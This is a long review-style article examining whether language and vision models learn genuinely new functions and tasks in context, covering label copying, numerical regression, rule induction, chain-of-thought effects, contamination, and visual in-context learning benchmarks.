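Language models rarely choose a label that is missing from the prompt's examples, even when its meaning fits the input. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models with up to 8 billion parameters eight examples all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models preferred "dog" to "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51–86% when the examples used both labels equally. When the examples had a mixture of nonsense labels, such as "foo" and "vex", the models gave "dog" a probability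 below 0.2%.

Liu argues that the result with nonsense labels contradicts the Bayesian account of in-context learning. That seems too strong, because after eight nonsense labels an ideal predictor would have good reason to predict another nonsense label, just as it might predict "cat" after eight examples with that answer.

### When copying gives the wrong answer

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a test in which the correct answer does not appear in the prompt. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words. For example, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. Other examples show combined forms, including one for "big one" that ends in -or-um. The model must then express "big many" for the new word "wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while reusing the endings of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

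Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of these two answers in 17 models. Six models gave the copied answer at least 70% of the combined probability, eight gave it at most 30%, and three were in between. Size did not determine the result, since Pythia-12B copied while the smaller, newer Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-4B applied the definitions. Like most of the other tests from 2025 and 2026, this one used fairly small open models, so it doesn't show how the largest current models behave.

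Copying may be a stage that some models pass through. Early in OLMo-2-7B's training, the closest example had more influence on the answer than the word "many" in the query. This reversed after 336 to 630 billion tokens. Accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could write the correct form without a list of choices at about 3.6 trillion.

Targeted training can produce the same change much faster. Yang and colleagues continued training SmolLM2-1.7B on text, 3% of which defined word endings and then used them. Within 50 million tokens, the copied answer's share of the probability fell from 82% to nearly zero. Fine-tuning the same model on exercises about newly defined labels and terms improved classification with made-up labels by 17.6 points on a set of questions, but did not change the result on word endings. Each kind of training mainly helped with tasks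 that used the prompt in the same way as the training text.

The prompt shows each ending separately, so even the models that passed this test only had to join two endings in the right order, not discover the rule themselves.

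## Do language models learn new numerical functions and rules?

When a prompt lists pairs of numbers, the correct output for a new input is usually not among them, so a language model can't succeed by copying a label. Garg and colleagues gave similar prompts to small transformers. But a language model has learned from a vast amount of text, and nobody chose or recorded which function families that text contains.

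### Regression by GPT-4 and Claude 3

In early 2024, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues ran the first broad test in *From Words to Numbers*. They gave twelve language models 50 numerical examples and asked for the output at a new input, with no explanation. They rounded the numbers to two decimal places and ran standard statistical programs on the same examples. In one test, the function was linear and took three variables, only one of which affected the output.

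| Method | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

The coefficients averaged 50, and rounding changed each input by 0.0025 on average, so even someone who knew the exact function would be off by about 0.125. Claude 3 Opus was therefore about as accurate as was possible with rounded inputs.

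Claude 3 Opus did worse when more variables mattered. On linear functions of ten variables, of which three were relevant, it was beaten by random forests and gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees. Fifty examples are more than enough for least squares to find ten coefficients. Whatever method Claude 3 Opus used for linear functions was less general than that of the small transformers, which came close to least squares with 20 variables.

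The models could have met standard benchmark functions in training, so Vacareanu and colleagues also wrote five functions of their own. One was a rising line with waves, for x between 0 and 100:

y = x + 10 sin(5πx/100) + 10 cos(6πx/100)

Eight of the ten most accurate methods on this function were language models. But a model could do very well here by drawing straight lines between neighbouring examples, without learning that the function contains a sine. With fifty random inputs, neighbours are 2 apart on average, and a straight line across a gap of that size is off by at most 0.3. Copying the output of the nearest input would be off by about 1.6 on average.

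Vacareanu and colleagues tested whether the models were only using nearest neighbours by comparing them with 70 nearest-neighbour variants, which combined seven neighbour counts, two weighting schemes and five distance measures. Claude 3 Opus and the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet beat all 70 on every dataset in this comparison, which is good evidence against simple lookup and averaging but weaker evidence against other local methods. With one input variable, the five distance measures are equivalent, so only 13 variants differ, and none reliably interpolates linearly between the points on either side of the query. The variant that weights the two closest examples by inverse distance does so only when they lie on opposite sides of the query, which happens about half the time.

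The language models struggled most with functions computed by neural networks with random weights. On two such datasets, Claude 3 Opus had an average rank of 17, behind linear regression at 10 and three standard nearest-neighbour variants at 10 to 15.5. Small neural networks fitted to the examples did best, so the examples contained usable information. Of the functions in the study, these probably look least like anything in a textbook, and they come closest to an unseen family. Two datasets are too few to show that unfamiliarity caused the poor results.

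### Functions with no formula to find

Akata and colleagues drew their test functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A Gaussian process's kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. They used one kernel that produces very smooth curves (the squared exponential) and one that produces jagged curves with no slope at any point (the Matérn ½). The length scale, which controls how far the correlation extends, was 1 or 8 for each kernel. The functions had one to four input variables, each between 0 and 29, and prompts contained up to 49 examples.

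They compared three Qwen-3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, with two references. The upper one was the expected error of nearest-example lookup. The lower one was Gaussian-process regression, which predicts

k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

where y lists the example outputs, K holds the correlations between the example inputs, k* holds those between the query and the examples (both scaled by the function's variance), and σ² is the noise variance. If the kernel is the true one, no method can have a lower average error.

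The Qwen models' errors were generally well below the lookup reference and approached the lower reference as the number of examples grew. The two larger models performed about equally well, and both did better than the smallest. On functions with a short length scale, some errors fell below the lower reference. No model could beat an exact reference on average, so this must be due to either chance or an imperfect fit.

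The range between success and failure is also narrow. Given the stated variances, always answering zero gives an average absolute error of 0.036, and knowing the function exactly would still give 0.025 because of the noise.

Akata and colleagues were impressed that the models did about as well with four input variables as with one. But in four dimensions, the nearest of 49 examples is typically about 7 units from the query. At that distance, the smooth kernel as printed gives a correlation below 0.05 even with the longer length scale, so the examples provide almost no information about the answer. The best prediction is then close to zero, and a model can therefore match the reference without learning the function.

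Results also varied between model families. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model occasionally beat the lookup reference, but the other Llama models never did. Both Mistral models did very poorly, and the larger did much worse than the smaller.

Even the one-variable results provide little evidence that the models discover rules. A function drawn from these processes has no short formula, and the best predictor is a weighted sum of the example outputs, with weights that depend on similarity. Good performance therefore shows that the models are good at smoothing over nearby examples.

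#### A preference for rough functions

To infer what kind of function the models are biased towards, Akata and colleagues then calculated how probable the models' predictions would be under different kernels. The predictions were most probable under the jagged kernel for functions of one variable, even when the true function was smooth, and under the smooth kernel for functions of three and four variables.

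A control undermines the one-variable result. When Gaussian-process regression with the smooth kernel made the predictions, the analysis again favoured the jagged kernel, because jagged kernels allow a wider spread of values. Correcting for this removed the preference for jagged kernels in some cases, although the models still seemed biased towards functions that change over short distances.

Akata and colleagues shifted these expectations by training small add-on matrices on smooth functions, using either supervised fine-tuning on the correct outputs or reinforcement learning that rewarded close answers. Both methods moved the error on new smooth functions towards the lower reference. After supervised training, predictions on jagged functions tended to become less probable under the kernels tested, but they became more probable after reinforcement learning. The researchers take this as some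 evidence that reinforcement learning generalises better. But the comparison relies on the same probability measure, and both kernels describe functions that a local smoother can handle.

### Giving the answer without the rule

*MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested models on rules that transform short lists of numbers. The rules used five operations: adding elements, copying them, swapping them, replacing them with constants, and multiplying by one number and adding another. For example, [A, B, C] → [B+C, B+C, C] turns [3, 4, 7] into [11, 11, 7]. Given five examples, a model had to state the rule in one test and apply it to a new list in another. The table shows the share of correct responses.

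| Model | Elements in the list | States the rule | Answers a new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3.5 | 8 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models' answers mostly do not depend on finding the right rule. In most of their tests, the models answered correctly much more often than they found the rule, but on lists of eight, GPT-4 found the rule more often than it answered correctly.

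Part of the gap would arise even in a model that always used a rule, because a wrong rule can give a right answer. Suppose the true rule copies the first element into the second place, but the model puts the smaller of the first two elements there. With digits from 0 to 9, the model would still be right 55% of the time. Wrong rules are unlikely to explain the whole gap for Claude 3.5. If a correctly stated rule always led to a correct answer, wrong rules would have to give the right answer in 63% of the cases where the model did not state the rule correctly.

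#### The perturbation control

Li and colleagues checked whether answers were easier to guess than rules by altering one of three examples so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.13 at stating the rule and from 0.66 to 0.15 at answering. Claude 3.5's fell from 0.37 to 0.07 and from 0.65 to 0.22, respectively. Li and colleagues infer that the two tasks are about equally difficult.

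The drop in accuracy rules out blind guessing, but it measures how much a model depends on its examples, which can be the same for two tasks even if one is easier. The drop is also evidence against simple lookup. If each answer depended only on the nearest of three examples, altering one at random would spoil about a third of the correct answers. GPT-4o lost 77% of its correct answers and Claude 3.5 lost 66%, so the models were probably combining several examples.

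#### Can a model use a rule it cannot state?

A model that fails to state a rule may still be using it. The small transformers of Garg and colleagues output only numbers, so they can't state a rule, yet their predictions on linear functions follow least squares closely. People likewise speak grammatically without being able to list the rules of grammar.

In a more informative comparison, GPT-4o's accuracy on new cases was 0.56 when it first stated a rule and then applied it, and 0.76 when it answered directly. The direct answers must have drawn on something that the stated rules left out. That could be similarity to the examples, or a rule that the network computes but doesn't put into words correctly.

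#### Near and far examples

Li and colleagues favour an explanation based on similarity. They used lists of five elements and varied how close the examples were to the query. In a "near" example, every element was within 1 of the corresponding element in the query, and in a "far" example, every element differed by more than 1. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy.

| Number of examples | Random examples | Near only | Far only |
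|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.61 |

Near examples clearly help. But copying a far example's output would almost never give the whole list correctly, so an accuracy of 0.61 requires a method that works on queries far from the examples. Even near examples don't supply the answer. In the paper's illustration, the example [3, 3, 7] → [10, 10, 7] is close to the query [3, 4, 7], but copying its output would be wrong. The model has to use part of the rule, namely that raising the second element by 1 raises the first two outputs by 1.

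In a further test, the researchers took problems that GPT-4o had solved and asked it about other lists under the same rule. When the examples were near the original query, accuracy could exceed 90% for lists within 1 of that query, but it fell as low as about 50% over the whole range of inputs. The model seems to learn a version of the rule that is reliable near the examples and less so elsewhere. Accuracy would also fall in this way if the model often fitted a slightly wrong rule, since wrong rules that match the examples tend to be most accurate near them.

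### Does written reasoning help?

A model that writes out its steps could try one functional form after another and check each against the examples. This would still count as in-context learning, and it might let the model handle function families that it cannot handle in a single pass.

Claude 3 Opus fitted a straight line to the wavy line and answered 40.69 when the prompt didn't tell it to give only a number. When it was told to do so, it answered 30.91, close to the true value of 30.86. On another problem, it wrote out a formula and gave the result as 436.60, close to the true value of 434.54. But when Vacareanu and colleagues evaluated the formula, they got 4,070.70, so the model's answer did not come from its stated method.

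Tests on whole datasets show a similar pattern. In MIRAGE, written step-by-step reasoning, also called chain of thought (CoT), lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on new lists from 0.76 to 0.57. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) examined correct answers that models reached with CoT. On list functions, the written rule failed while the model's implicit inference succeeded 7.5 times as often as the reverse. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) compared eight models on four games with hidden rules and found that models trained to reason did worse on unusual rules than models that weren't.

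Checking candidate rules seems to matter more than writing one down. In MIRAGE, GPT-4o stated the rule correctly 66% of the time when it could propose five candidates, see which examples each got wrong, and revise them over up to three rounds. It was 79% accurate on new lists, slightly better than when it answered directly. Committing to a single written rule loses information, and checking recovers some of it.

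#### Finding the rule before seeing the query

A model that sees the query together with the examples can look for the closest match. In *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use two models to prevent this. The first reads the examples without the query and writes a general strategy, and the second applies the strategy to the query. The researchers kept the second model's weights fixed and trained the first by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended mainly on whether the second model answered correctly.

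The table gives the accuracy on types of task left out of this training, all from BIG-Bench, a public collection of language tasks.

| Model | Ordinary prompt with examples | Strategy written first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 53.3% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 55.6% | 63.0% |

Without special training, even GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost accuracy on these tasks, though GPT-5 rose from 85.5% to 97.9% on a set of questions that require several implicit steps. Training turned the loss into a gain for the small Qwen model. Most of that gain depended on writing the strategy, since the trained model improved by only about 2 points with an ordinary prompt.

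Wang and colleagues argue that training taught the model to find what several examples have in common. They cite the finding that removing one of three examples changed the written rule much less after training, with their measure of change falling from 0.325 to 0.087. But a model that had learned to recognise the type of task and write a standard strategy for it would also depend less on any one example. The advantage over ordinary prompts was 12 points with one example and shrank as examples were added, which fits this explanation at least as well as theirs. The held-out tasks were also new only to this extra training, and Qwen's original training text may well have included similar ones.

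#### Structures that exist only in the prompt

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, partly avoid this problem by placing unrelated words at random on a line or grid. The prompt doesn't show the layout. It gives a long sequence in which each word is next to the previous one on the grid (for lines, it gives pairs of neighbours). It then gives examples of a rule such as "two steps down", and the model must apply the rule to another word. Moving two steps is a familiar operation, but the model has to learn from the prompt where each word lies.

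Four open models with up to 27 billion weights did poorly, even though words that were close on the grid had become close in the models' internal states. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better on lines, where they partly succeeded, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash solved the grid tasks almost perfectly. So both models could learn the rule from the examples, but they had trouble working out the layout well enough to use it.

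Removing the written reasoning consistently made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse but sometimes improved Flash substantially. These models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

More recent tests still show a gap between using rules and stating them. In the *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) text games, people outperformed the strongest model by 13% at solving tasks efficiently and by 30% at stating the rule, although the best models came close to human efficiency on some tasks. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), which tests models on rule-discovery games, cites another 2026 result that written reasoning does not always improve induction and can make it worse.

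*AdaExploreBench* (2026) points out that most such tests fix the examples in advance. Its tasks let the model choose which inputs to try. The model can then compare two candidate rules by trying an input for which they give different outputs, however far it is from the earlier examples. Choosing such inputs and answering correctly on them would be better evidence of rule learning than accuracy near a fixed set of examples.

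### The contamination problem

Contamination means that the test material, or something very similar, was in the training data. A model may have seen the exact examples, the same function with different examples, or other functions of the same form. Only the last matters for whether a family is unseen, and it is the hardest to rule out.

Vacareanu and colleagues checked whether the models might have memorised the test data. They generated fresh random inputs and wrote some of the functions themselves, so a model is unlikely to have seen the exact examples or those functions. They also told three models the names of the standard benchmarks, because a model that had memorised a benchmark should do better if it knew the name. The names made no significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. Falcon 40B, whose training data is public, could also do some regression, though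 less well than newer models.

None of these checks shows whether the function family itself was new to the model. The wavy line is a trend plus two cycles, a form people might use to describe seasonal sales or temperatures. Searching the training text for the formula would not show whether the model had seen this form, because it could also appear as a table of measurements, code or a verbal description. A family also doesn't count as unseen if one the model was trained on closely approximates it, and a model that has learned to smooth data can approximate almost any gentle curve in one variable.

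*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviewed 186 papers on whether language models can replace specialised models for structured data, such as graphs and time series, and found the same difficulty. Where direct tests existed, language models appeared to match specialised models because of contamination, unequal access to information, or computation done outside the language model.

Contamination is less likely to explain failures, since it should make a task easier, but failures may have other causes. Rezaee cites an experiment in which changing only how a prompt described a graph changed accuracy by 5 to 62 percentage points, depending on the task. A model may also fail because it received too few examples, which could have happened when Llama models had to sort words by a random linear rule.

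Fine-tuning on known functions, as Zhang and colleagues did with LLaMA-3, does not guarantee that a function family is new to the model either. That would require training a language model from scratch on text whose function families are known, and nobody has done this at the scale of current models.

### From small models to large ones

Because large models are so hard to test, the case that they cannot learn new families rests heavily on experiments with small ones. The argument runs as follows:

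1. Small transformers trained on a few known families do not learn families outside them or their span.
2. Large language models are also transformers, and they also learn by predicting what comes next.
3. Greater size and broader training give a model more families, but do not change how it handles a prompt that fits none of them.
4. Large language models therefore also only select among, blend or combine families they know.

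The first premise is well supported, but only by models trained on a few function families. Even Zhang and colleagues used at most 16 base functions.

The second premise is true but leaves out important differences. The small models read each number as a single quantity and have to answer in one pass. Language models usually read numbers as strings of tokens, and they can write intermediate steps, check them and, if they have the tools, run code. Developers may also train them further with rewards for correct answers, and the results for Qwen3-4B suggest that such training can improve how a model uses a written rule.

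Premise 3 is the weakest, because the method a network uses can change with its training. In experiments by Raventós and colleagues, transformers stopped relying on stored tasks once they had trained on enough linear functions. If something similar happens with families, a model trained on three of them is weak evidence about one trained on thousands. Greater size could also hinder generalisation, since larger networks in those experiments needed more tasks before they generalised. There is some evidence that the methods of language models change too, such as OLMo-2-7B's shift from copying word endings to applying their definitions.

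Someone who accepts the conclusion can answer any apparent counterexample by saying that the function family must have been in the training text. Without a record of the function families in that text, this reply is compatible with every possible result, so it can't support the conclusion. For the same reason, success on a newly written formula doesn't show that the model uses a general procedure.

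Language models have done well on linear functions with one relevant variable and on curves with many nearby examples, but worse on linear functions of ten variables, random neural networks and hidden grids. This could be because they combine a stock of familiar forms with a good way of smoothing data, or because they have a more general method but can do only a limited amount of calculation before answering. Testing the same model on the same unfamiliar functions, with and without room to write and check its steps, would help distinguish these explanations. If calculation is the limit, the extra steps should help most on functions of many variables, where smoothing fails.

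## Evidence from images

Two kinds of model learn from prompts that contain images. Vision-language models take pictures and text and answer in text, for instance with an object's name or a caption. They can often answer by copying a label from the prompt, as text classifiers can. Image-to-image models take pairs of pictures, such as a photograph and a drawing of its outlines, and have to make the same change to a new photograph. The correct output isn't in the prompt, although copying can still earn a surprisingly good score.

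### Voting with similar pictures

Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, studied two open vision-language models, IDEFICS and OpenFlamingo, each with about 9 billion weights. They chose examples at random or by similarity to the query, measured with CLIP, a network that represents pictures and text in a common space. They then compared IDEFICS with a neighbour vote over the same similar examples, weighting each example by exp(S), where S is its similarity to the query. A similarity of 0.9 gives only 11% more weight than one of 0.8, so this is close to a plain majority vote.

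The table shows results with 16 examples. The figures are percentages, except that captions have their own scale, on which higher is better.

| Task | IDEFICS, random examples | IDEFICS, similar examples | Vote over the similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 50 | 76 | 81 |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 24 | 75 | 80 |
| Hateful memes (yes or no) | 52 | 63 | 62 |
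| Sentiment of a sentence shown as a picture | 58 | 83 | 83 |
| VQAv2 (questions about photographs) | 55 | 56 | 43 |
| OK-VQA (questions that need outside knowledge) | 43 | 47 | 15 |
| VizWiz (questions from visually impaired people) | 30 | 34 | 44 |
| COCO (captions) | 104 | 106 | 59 |

On the four classification tasks, the vote did about as well as the model or better. Baldassini and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is useless for classification when you can search for similar examples. Most of the model's accuracy certainly came from the search. IDEFICS still scored 69% on ImageNet when they deleted the example pictures and left only the labels, but it scored 0.2% when they kept similar pictures and used random labels.

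These results don't show that the model takes a vote. The search reduces 1,000 possible labels to a handful, and a model could then pick the one that best fits the query. The order of the examples also affected IDEFICS's accuracy, but it would not affect a vote. The similar examples normally ran from least to most similar, and reversing them lowered accuracy on the sentiment task from 83% to 68%.

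Part of that drop may come from a bias towards the last example. In question answering with similar examples, IDEFICS gave exactly the same answer as the last example in 12% of cases, not counting "yes" and "no". For captions, the share was 24% with four examples and 4% with 32. The last example was also the most similar, so some of these copies may have been correct. But when Baldassini and colleagues put the most similar example first, the model still copied the later examples more often.

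Voting fails on most open-ended tasks because the right caption or answer usually isn't in the prompt. VizWiz is an exception, perhaps because a few answers are very common there. On the other question sets and on captions, IDEFICS did better than the vote, so it must have used the query and not just the example answers.

Similar examples helped less in *What Factors Affect Multi-Modal In-Context Learning?* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which tested six models, including GPT-4V and Gemini-Pro. Choosing three similar examples instead of three random ones improved the average score by 3.84%. Baldassini and colleagues searched whole training sets and used more examples, so they were probably more likely to find one with the right label.

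#### Do the example pictures matter?

With randomly chosen examples, removing the examples' pictures from question-answering prompts, but keeping the query's, lowered the scores of IDEFICS by only 1.2 to 1.5 points. Removing the example questions lowered scores by 3.5 points on average, and replacing them with random questions lowered scores by 9.5. Baldassini and colleagues infer that this kind of in-context learning depends mainly on text.

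A system that understood the task perfectly might show the same pattern, though. Someone who can already answer "What colour is the bus?" doesn't need to see the buses in earlier questions, because the query states the task in words. Pictures matter more when they are the only input. Without them, and again with random examples, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 50% to 39%. With the wrong pictures it fell to 7%, so the model was sensitive to whether pictures and labels matched. OpenFlamingo, however, did slightly better on ImageNet without the example pictures (21%) than with them (19%).

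### Three-legged peacocks

A model can get the answer from the similarity search or from uneven label counts, so a better test would remove both. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with pictures that contradict what a model expects. When a vision-language model is shown a peacock with three legs and asked how many legs are visible, it often answers "2". The model may be unable to count the legs, or it may recognise a peacock and recall that peacocks have two.

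The study used five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, judging which way an object faces, and judging where one object is relative to another. Of the 1,160 test pictures, 650 showed something ordinary and 510 showed something altered, such as a diamond-shaped stop sign. Two people had to agree on the answer for every picture.

Wang and colleagues chose the examples at random rather than by similarity to the query, and balanced the labels as evenly as possible. With five possible leg counts and 16 examples, each count appears about three times, so picking the most common label would be right about a fifth of the time. The prompts mixed ordinary and altered pictures and never included the query picture.

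Sixteen in-context examples raised Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose 15.1 points on altered pictures and fell 1.6 points on ordinary ones. This suggests that the examples taught more than the answer format, since learning the format should have helped with both kinds of picture. Models with around 30 billion parameters from five families all improved on the two kinds combined, by 9.7 to 30.3 points. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on altered pictures.

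The next table shows how the content of the examples affected leg counting in Qwen3-VL 32B.

| Sixteen examples of | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no examples) | 32.1% |
| Counting legs | 54.4% |
| Counting legs, with blank pictures | 28.4% |
| Counting flat shapes | 43.5% |
| Naming the colours of animals | 34.6% |
| Naming the shapes of traffic signs | 25.2% |

The model did worse with blank-picture examples than with no examples, so it needed the pictures and not just the list of answers. Counting flat shapes helped it count animals' legs. Copying from a similar picture can't easily explain this, because the shapes look nothing like animals. In a separate test on simple drawings, 32 examples with shuffled labels lowered the 235-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 81.1% to 57.5%. The 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy barely changed, which suggests it made little use of the labels.

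A model might also raise its score by learning that strange pictures are common and avoiding the usual answer. Guessing among the four other leg counts would be right 25% of the time. Qwen3-VL 32B went from 4.2% to 35.8% on altered animals, which is not far above that. But its accuracy on ordinary animals fell by only 7 points, so it can't have avoided the usual answer everywhere. Google's Gemma-4 31B rose from 21.3% to 70.1% on altered animals, far above what guessing would give.

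The gains on object direction, 21 points for the 32-billion-parameter model and 39.8 for the largest, are less convincing. All the altered objects and none of the ordinary ones faced up or down, so the examples may have helped partly by showing that "up" and "down" were likely answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this task can't separate the effect of rare directions from that of expectations about particular objects.

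#### What this changes about the earlier result

The study is evidence against the suspicion that vision-language models ignore the example pictures, at least for large recent models. It doesn't refute the finding about voting, because Wang and colleagues did not run a neighbour vote on their prompts. Such a vote would probably do badly on legs, since the most similar picture is likely to show the same species but not the same number of legs. It might do fairly well on colours, because colour largely determines how similar two pictures look. A model could still use a neighbour vote when the prompt contains near-duplicates of the query, and process the pictures in more detail when it doesn't.

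The study also provides little evidence that models learn new tasks. Wang and colleagues argue that the examples make a model use an ability it already has. In support, they hid the parts of each picture that the model had internally identified with the expected answer, such as "peacock". Given no examples, Qwen3-VL 32B then counted legs with 46.3% accuracy, up from 32.1%, so it could evidently already count some of the legs. Hiding an equal number of random parts instead lowered its accuracy to 28.2%.

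Examples did not reliably improve counting, which was weak to begin with. Wang and colleagues made 450 pictures of 8 to 16 simple shapes, so that expectations about animals would not affect the answers. Examples raised accuracy on some counts but lowered it on others, such as 10 and 15, as one would expect from family selection.

### From new images to new tasks

Image-to-image models allow a more direct test, because the experimenter can ask for a transformation the model was not trained on. In *Beyond Model Size*, Khatri, Landgraf and colleagues (2026) trained TinyVICL, a very small model with 1 million weights, on about 70,000 images. It learned seven tasks: removing rain, removing noise, filling in missing parts, sharpening, estimating depth, finding edges, and segmentation (dividing a picture into labelled regions). They compared it with larger models, including LVM, which has 7 billion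 weights and was trained on 50 image datasets. Most models received two example pairs.

The researchers tested TinyVICL on steps increasingly far from its training, much like the ladder of shifts for numerical functions: first new images, then a new way of colouring the output, and finally a new task. They also included two copy baselines, one that returns the query picture unchanged and one that returns the output picture of an example. The table gives typical errors (the square root of the mean squared error), which are comparable only within a row.

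| Shift for TinyVICL | Return the query | Return an example's output | TinyVICL | LVM | MAE-VQGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images: removing rain | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| New coding: depth shown from blue to red | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| New task: colouring a grey photograph | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

(MAE-VQGAN is a model that learned by filling in missing parts of figures from computer-vision papers.)

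Of the changes tested, TinyVICL handled new images best. It removed rain from them better than models up to 7,000 times its size, though LVM and MAE-VQGAN had not explicitly trained on that task. It also detected edges better than the other models, but its F1 score fell to 31%, from 77% on images from the training datasets. F1 accounts for both missed and false detections, and a perfect score is 100%.

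With the new depth colours, only MAE-VQGAN did better than copying, and only slightly. TinyVICL had learned to show depth in shades of grey. When Khatri and colleagues gave it examples in that coding, its error fell from 0.55 to 0.26, and LVM's fell from 0.54 to 0.33. Some of this improvement may come from differences in pixel values between colour and grey maps. Swapping light and dark gives a cleaner comparison, because one grey map is then the exact negative of the other. The swap alone raised TinyVICL's error from 0.26 to 0.31 and LVM's from 0.33 to 0.47.

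Colouring was the only task in the study that TinyVICL had not trained on, and TinyVICL failed at it. Its error was low because it mostly returned the grey photograph, which already has the right outlines and brightness. The query-copying baseline, which returns the photograph unchanged, had a lower error than any model. LVM, which had trained on colouring, added sensible colours but scored worse because it builds pictures from a limited set of visual pieces and can't reproduce fine detail. Without the query-copying baseline, TinyVICL would have appeared to generalise to a new task better than models thousands of times larger.

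### Six models and 106 tests

One new task is too few to support a general conclusion. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (Halady, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much broader benchmark, VIBE, which combines 12 tasks and 14 datasets into 106 tests, with images ranging from paintings to brain scans. Each of the six models saw one example pair per query. Both studies come from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and share an author, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence.

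The next table shows scores for four of the models on five of the tests. The tests use different measures, but a perfect score is always 1.

| Test | Return the example's output | SD-VICL | MAE-VQGAN | LVM | Painter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes around single animals | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Boxes around people in low light | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Fluid in scans of the retina | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
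| Outlines of cracks | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Body landmarks on birds | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The first row shows why a copy baseline is necessary. Photographers tend to put an animal in the middle of the frame, so a box copied from another photograph often overlaps the right area enough to count as correct. Most of the 0.65 score can therefore be achieved without looking at the query. Copying scores almost nothing on the crack outlines, so SD-VICL's 0.62 there is real evidence that it used both the example and the query.

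Averaged over all tasks, SD-VICL ranked first and PromptDiffusion ranked below the copying baseline. However, VIBE has no baseline that returns the query image unchanged, so its results on repairing pictures are harder to judge. On colouring, for example, Painter and DeLVM (a smaller relative of LVM) returned the grey photograph and still scored well on some measures.

#### Reverting to a trained task

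Halady and colleagues conclude that most of these models switch between the tasks they trained on. Several models kept the segmentation colours from their training even when the example used different ones. Painter had learned to brighten dark photographs, and it brightened dark pictures even when the example showed noise removal.

Painter had learned to draw grey depth maps from a dataset of indoor photographs. Given another photograph from that dataset and an example of a grey photograph being coloured, it still drew a depth map. It seems to have inferred the task from the look of the input pictures rather than from the example's output. Khatri and colleagues similarly found that most models produced segmentations when prompted with coloured depth maps.

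This resembles family selection done poorly. A good selector would compare each trained task with the example pair and reject depth estimation, because the example output was plainly not a depth map. These models often chose the wrong task even when they had trained on the right one.

Halady and colleagues trace the problem to training prompts that shared the same layout and came from a fixed set of tasks. A model could do well on them by recognising the task, without inferring how the two example pictures correspond. MAE-VQGAN was trained on figures with varied layouts, so finding correspondences helped it more during training. It follows new colour codings better than most of the other models, although its pictures are often poor.

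#### Matching parts of pictures

SD-VICL had no training on example pairs. It uses Stable Diffusion, an image generation model, and changes that model's attention so that parts of the query draw on corresponding parts of the example. If a dark line in the example photograph became white in the example output, a dark line in the query will tend to become white too.

This looks like nearest-example lookup applied to parts of a picture, with a similarity measure that Stable Diffusion learned for another purpose. Such lookup would explain why SD-VICL can handle new colours and unfamiliar tasks. It doesn't need a general concept of an edge, as long as it can match one crack to another. It should do worse when the correct output depends on more than local appearance, and on depth it was only slightly better than copying for indoor scenes and worse than copying for underwater ones.

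Matching may be the right method for marking cracks, rather than a shortcut. In VIBE, it generalised further than most of the training on example pairs.

### Is a new colour coding a new task?

It is less clear what counts as a function family for images than for numbers. One can describe many of these tasks in two stages:

output = c(g(x))

Here x is the photograph, g measures a property v of each point, and c turns v into a colour. For edge detection, v is 1 on an edge and 0 elsewhere. Setting c(v) = v gives white edges on black, and c(v) = 1 − v gives black edges on white.

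LVM was trained on black edges, but Khatri and colleagues' examples showed white ones. When they switched the examples to black edges, LVM's F1 score rose from 7.5% to 23%. The two outputs have opposite colours at every point, but both require the same analysis of the photograph. It therefore seems best to treat them as members of one family, c(v) = a + bv, with different values of a and b. Under this definition, changing the colour coding relabels an old task, just as calling favourable reviews "foo" does.

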